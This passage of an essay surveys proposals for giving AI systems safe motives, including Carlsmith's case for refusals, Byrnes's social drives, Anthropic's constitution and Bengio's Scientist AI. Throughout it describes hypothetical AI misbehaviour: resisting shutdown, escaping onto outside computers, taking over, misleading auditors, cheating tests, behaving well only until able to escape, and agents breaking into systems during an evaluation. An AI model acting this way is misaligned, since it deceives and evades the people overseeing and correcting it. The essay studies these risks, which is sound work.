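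According to Pope, we like ice cream because our brains reward us for eating sugar and fat. Somebody tries it, gets the reward and wants more. Without the reward, the taste would not have developed, so Pope advises against rewarding an AI for doing bad things. He accepts that this isn't easy, since the reward often comes from another network and nobody knows exactly what that network rewards. It is harder still when the developers can't recognise the bad behaviour, as when a program passes its tests by cheating.

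*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* suggests comparing training to selective breeding, which, unlike natural selection, allows for a developer's intentions. A breeder who wants fast dogs can notice that the fastest one bites and decide not to breed from it. But breeders mostly choose dogs by their behaviour, so a dog that bites only when nobody is looking would still be chosen. This is close to what the supplement treats as the basic similarity between evolution and training, that both blindly adjust the internals until they produce the required behaviour.

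Our history shows that optimising for one thing can produce a desire for another. But we can't infer from it how often AI training will do this, or how much the resulting desire will differ from the one the developers intended.

### Does a safe machine need our values?

Carlsmith finds the first premise plausible but not certain, and his main reply doesn't depend on rejecting it. He calls an AI's motives human-like if human concepts structure them. A machine motivated to make as many paperclips as possible would have human-like motives in this sense if its concept of a paperclip matched ours. So human-like motives may not be safe, and Carlsmith argues that safe motives need not be fully human-like.

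Even an AI that shared our long-term aims exactly might take over the world, because doing so could let it achieve more of what we want. Carlsmith would prefer AIs that follow instructions and refuse what he calls rogue behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or escaping onto outside computers. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this is the better first goal, but expect the attempt to fail.

Carlsmith means a refusal to take the action itself, whatever its results. Suppose that telling the truth today will lead you to tell five lies next week. You should lie today if your aim is to tell as few lies as possible, but if you simply refuse to lie, you will tell the truth. Similarly, an AI that refuses to resist shutdown doesn't have to calculate whether the world would be better if it kept running.

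If safety depends on such refusals, slightly wrong motives may be good enough. Carlsmith imagines two AIs, one motivated by honesty and the other by "schmonesty", a different concept that leads to the same behaviour in training. Schmonesty might, for instance, allow misleading statements about events more than a century ago. The second AI is dangerous only if it encounters a situation where the two concepts differ and then does something catastrophic. We trust many people even though they, too, disagree about what honesty requires in unusual cases.

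He compares recognising cats in photographs with searching for the most cat-like image possible. A program with a slightly odd concept of a cat can still recognise cats in most unfamiliar photographs, but its search may find an image that scores highly only because the concept is odd. An AI that maximises a long-term goal is more like the program when it searches, while one that checks whether an action is forbidden is more like the program when it recognises cats.

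Human motives don't all have to be moral. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of hunger, which good people feel too, although almost anyone would steal if they had no other way to eat. Most societies therefore try to let people meet basic needs honestly. Developers could similarly satisfy those of an AI's wants that take little to satisfy, so that it has no reason to break rules to get them.

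Carlsmith also questions the assumption that taking over the world would have almost no downside for the AI. An AI with some desire for power might still be content with what it has, dislike the actions required or fear the consequences of failure. Developers can make the attempt less attractive by limiting what the AI can do. This argument seems right for AIs of moderate ability, but it is less reassuring about a superintelligence that could succeed easily in many ways.

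Carlsmith has found a gap in the argument, because an AI's strange motives don't imply that it will do something catastrophic in the situations it meets. But somebody still has to show that training can produce dependable refusals. Eight months after Carlsmith wrote, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation.

### Finding a way round the rules

A capable agent may follow every rule and still find a harmful way to reach its goal. AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem, because when a new rule blocks one route, the agent can look for the closest alternative that the rules don't forbid. Suppose a company tells an AI to increase profits and never to lie to the auditors. The AI could give the auditors true figures that create a false impression. If the company forbids that too, the AI could make sure the auditors never ask.

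This weakens the comparison with recognising cats. Nobody chooses ordinary cat photographs to fool the program, but an agent looking for the most profitable action its rules allow will tend to find where those rules are weakest. If schmonesty allows one kind of deception, the agent may well use it for profit.

Carlsmith regards this as perhaps the central difficulty. He notes that it would arise even for an AI that followed human moral ideals perfectly, if the AI also had a long-term goal and enough ways to gain power. An AI must also give its rules the right weight. If it cares too little about avoiding lies, it will lie when the stakes are high, but if it cares about nothing else, it may refuse to say anything in case it turns out to be false.

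He concedes that alien motives make these problems worse, because it is harder to predict how such motives will apply to a new case. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on a superintelligence whose motives we don't understand, and he hopes that developers can get enough help from less capable AIs to find a better method before anyone has to rely on one.

Commenters on his essay thought he was still too hopeful. One argued that developers mostly reward results, so an AI will learn to pursue results deeply and follow rules only superficially. Another said that good behaviour so far is weak evidence, because an AI that cared only about reward would also behave well until it could escape control. Carlsmith had complained that pessimists count AIs' failures as evidence but ignore their successes. Both points have some merit. Good behaviour is stronger evidence when the model can't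 tell whether it is being watched, or can't plan around being watched.

### Building in drives or a character

Humans are sometimes kind and honest, so developers could try to copy what makes them so. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explores this in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He considers a hypothetical AI that learns as the human brain does, rather than a language model. Its programmers would have to write a reward function, the code that determines what the machine is rewarded for, and Byrnes looks to human social drives for ideas.

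Byrnes concentrates on two of these drives. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think a friend is happy and unpleasant to think they are suffering. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think someone we admire thinks well of us, and he believes it grows into pride in being a certain kind of person. He would leave out the drives that make us enjoy an enemy's suffering or want to pick fights.

Sympathy alone would give the machine a goal to maximise, and it might strap everybody to tables and drip heroin into them. Byrnes hopes that pride in being honest and respecting people's wishes would prevent this. He discusses three ways in which the combination could fail:

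- The machine might care about the wrong things. It could be as indifferent to people as most of us are to bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.
- People may behave well partly because others could catch and shame them, which a superintelligence would have little reason to fear.
- The desire for happy people might gradually defeat the pride in good conduct, for example by slowly changing what society approves of.

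In reply to the last worry, Byrnes reasons that very strong sympathy would override everything else and very weak sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between should be useful without overriding the rest. He admits this argument isn't conclusive. A light switch also has two extremes, but no useful position between them.

The source of the pride also matters. A machine that wants a particular person's approval may learn to seem honest, since approval depends on how it comes across. Byrnes would rather start from a dislike of being confused, which he thinks led to his own pride in working things out and telling people the truth. His favourite plan is to build an AI with this temperament that studies the dangers of superintelligence and tells people their options. He expects this plan to fail but prefers it to the alternatives.

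Pope is much more optimistic, because he thinks human values come from fairly simple learning processes that resemble those in current AI. Yudkowsky had said it would be hard to make an AI duplicate a strawberry, cell for cell, without destroying the world. Pope replied that nobody could raise a child to care only about duplicating strawberries either. The easiest goals to teach a model are those with many examples, and developers have vast numbers of examples of people acting on human values. This is a good reason to aim for familiar motives instead of a single exact goal. But human writing also contains plenty of cruelty and deceit, so familiar motives aren't necessarily good.

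Anthropic takes a similar approach with its commercial Claude models. In January 2026 it published a new constitution describing the character it wants them to have, which it uses in training. Most of the document explains reasons and encourages good judgement, because no list of rules can cover every case. For example, if Claude followed a rule to recommend professional help whenever a user discusses emotions, even when this didn't help the user, it might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. This is the reasoning of the persona selection model, in which each training example is evidence about a character.

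Besides relying on character, the constitution absolutely forbids a few things, such as helping to make weapons that could kill huge numbers of people. It also places a very high priority on Claude not undermining human oversight, in case training has gone wrong in a way that neither Claude nor Anthropic has noticed. Claude may refuse a task it finds wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape. These are the kind of refusals Carlsmith wants. But describing a good character doesn't show that training produces one, or that the model will keep that character when a task gives it a strong reason not to.

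### Leaving out the goals

Some researchers want to build AI with neither an optimiser's goals nor a person's motives. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would not act in the world or try to bring anything about. One main part would produce theories to explain the evidence, and the other would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how likely its answers are to be right.

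A language model learns to continue text as its writers would, so it also learns to flatter and deceive. A Scientist AI would instead try to explain why somebody wrote the text. If a salesman writes that a car has never broken down, the Scientist AI should consider that he may have written it because it is true or because he wants to sell the car. Bengio has compared current AIs to actors and his proposed Scientist AI to a psychologist, who can understand a dangerous person without behaving like one.

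Bengio and colleagues suggest using such a machine as a guardrail for AI agents. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance was too high. The highest acceptable chance would have to depend on how often the agents act. If they took a million actions a day, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious harm, we should expect ten serious harms a day.

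The proposal separates understanding from wanting, which is possible in principle on the optimisation view. In practice, someone could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. Companies want machines that finish jobs, so a safe predictor would not stop them from building agents. The predictor could still make those agents safer if it understood the world at least as well as they did.

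Eric Drexler objects more broadly that safety researchers assume any sufficiently capable system will resemble an animal, with one point of view, one sequence of actions and a struggle to survive. Animals are like this because they evolved as individuals that had to survive to reproduce, and AI systems don't have that history. In earlier work, Drexler described advanced AI as a collection of services, with no single agent pursuing a goal of its own. One system might design a bridge, another check the design and another estimate its cost.

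Drexler calls the optimisation view anthropomorphic too, because economists and philosophers developed the model of a rational agent as an idealised picture of a person. That origin doesn't make the model wrong for machines, just as the origin of our social abilities doesn't make them useless. But Drexler is right that a system can be very capable without being a single agent. His objection is less reassuring about systems that developers deliberately train to act as agents over long tasks, since that training gives them some of what evolution gave animals.

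### Should an assistant seem human?

How human an assistant seems to its users is separate from what motivates it. ELIZA seemed human to some people although it had no motives, and a machine with human-like motives could speak in a flat voice and keep reminding users that it was a machine.

In *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents*, Peter, Riemer and West (2025) argue that telling people not to anthropomorphise chatbots will become less and less useful, because chatbots now converse in such human-like ways. They see benefits in this. For example, someone who doesn't understand a medical leaflet can ask questions in ordinary words and get a patient reply. But the same abilities make it easier to deceive and manipulate people on a large scale, especially if a system can infer someone's personality from what they write.

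Making assistants seem less human would not remove all of that danger. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments was most persuasive when it wrote faster and at greater length than any person could. A rule against human-sounding speech might protect lonely users from false friendship but do little to stop a machine from overwhelming them with claims.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, is most concerned about machines that seem conscious. In an August 2025 essay, he argued that developers could soon build one by combining features that already exist or nearly do, such as fluent speech, a long memory, an empathetic personality and claims to have experiences. He sees no evidence that current AIs are conscious, but he worries that many people will believe they are and campaign for their rights, which would distract from the interests of people and animals. He wants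 companies to build AI "for people; not to be a person", and to avoid designing it to claim feelings such as shame or jealousy.

This advice is sensible when a company would add such claims only to keep users attached. It is harder to apply to a language model, which can learn to talk about feelings from human text without anybody intending it. Training the model to deny having feelings could produce a character that has none or one that hides them, and developers would not want to teach it to hide things. It may be better to train the model to say that nobody knows whether it has feelings.

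China's rules for services of this kind took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 covered AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. It proposed that providers tell users they are talking to a machine, remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over if a user threatened suicide. Shortly before the rules took effect, the South China Morning Post (July 2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents.

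A reminder can correct a false belief, but it may not change how someone feels. Barrett and Keil's participants pictured God much as they would a person, even though they firmly believed he was not like one. The break and the human helper may help more than the label, because they don't depend on changing the user's impression.

### The cost of each mistake

Suppose an AI agent that manages a company's customer records deletes some files it should have kept, apologises and promises to be more careful. Guilt and the fear of losing their job would usually motivate a person to keep that promise. But if the agent optimises only for finishing tasks, it may apologise because apologies earned approval in training, and it will delete files again whenever that helps. If the company trusts the promise as it would a person's, it will lose more records. If people made the same mistake with a superintelligence,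 they might have no chance to correct it.

The opposite mistake is to treat a system with human-like dispositions as just an optimiser. Developers who make this mistake may look only at scores and ignore what the training examples teach the model about its character. They would have had no particular reason, for example, to expect the emergent misalignment that followed training on insecure code. They might also lose useful work by restricting a trustworthy system too tightly. And if a machine with a human-like psychology can suffer, as Dietrich and colleagues suggest, they might mistreat it without noticing.

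When the company decides what the agent may do, it makes sense to guard mainly against the first mistake. If a bad deletion would cost £1 million, and backups and human approval cost £5,000, the precautions are worth paying for if they cut the chance of that loss by more than 0.5 percentage points. The company doesn't have to believe that the agent is an optimiser to take them, just as many firms require two signatures on a large cheque even though they trust their accountants.

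The balance is different when developers decide how to train the agent. If they choose examples that suggest a conscientious character and the agent turns out to have no real character, they may have wasted little more than effort. But if the agent is an optimiser, the training could also make it better at sounding conscientious, and the company might then decide it no longer needs the backups.
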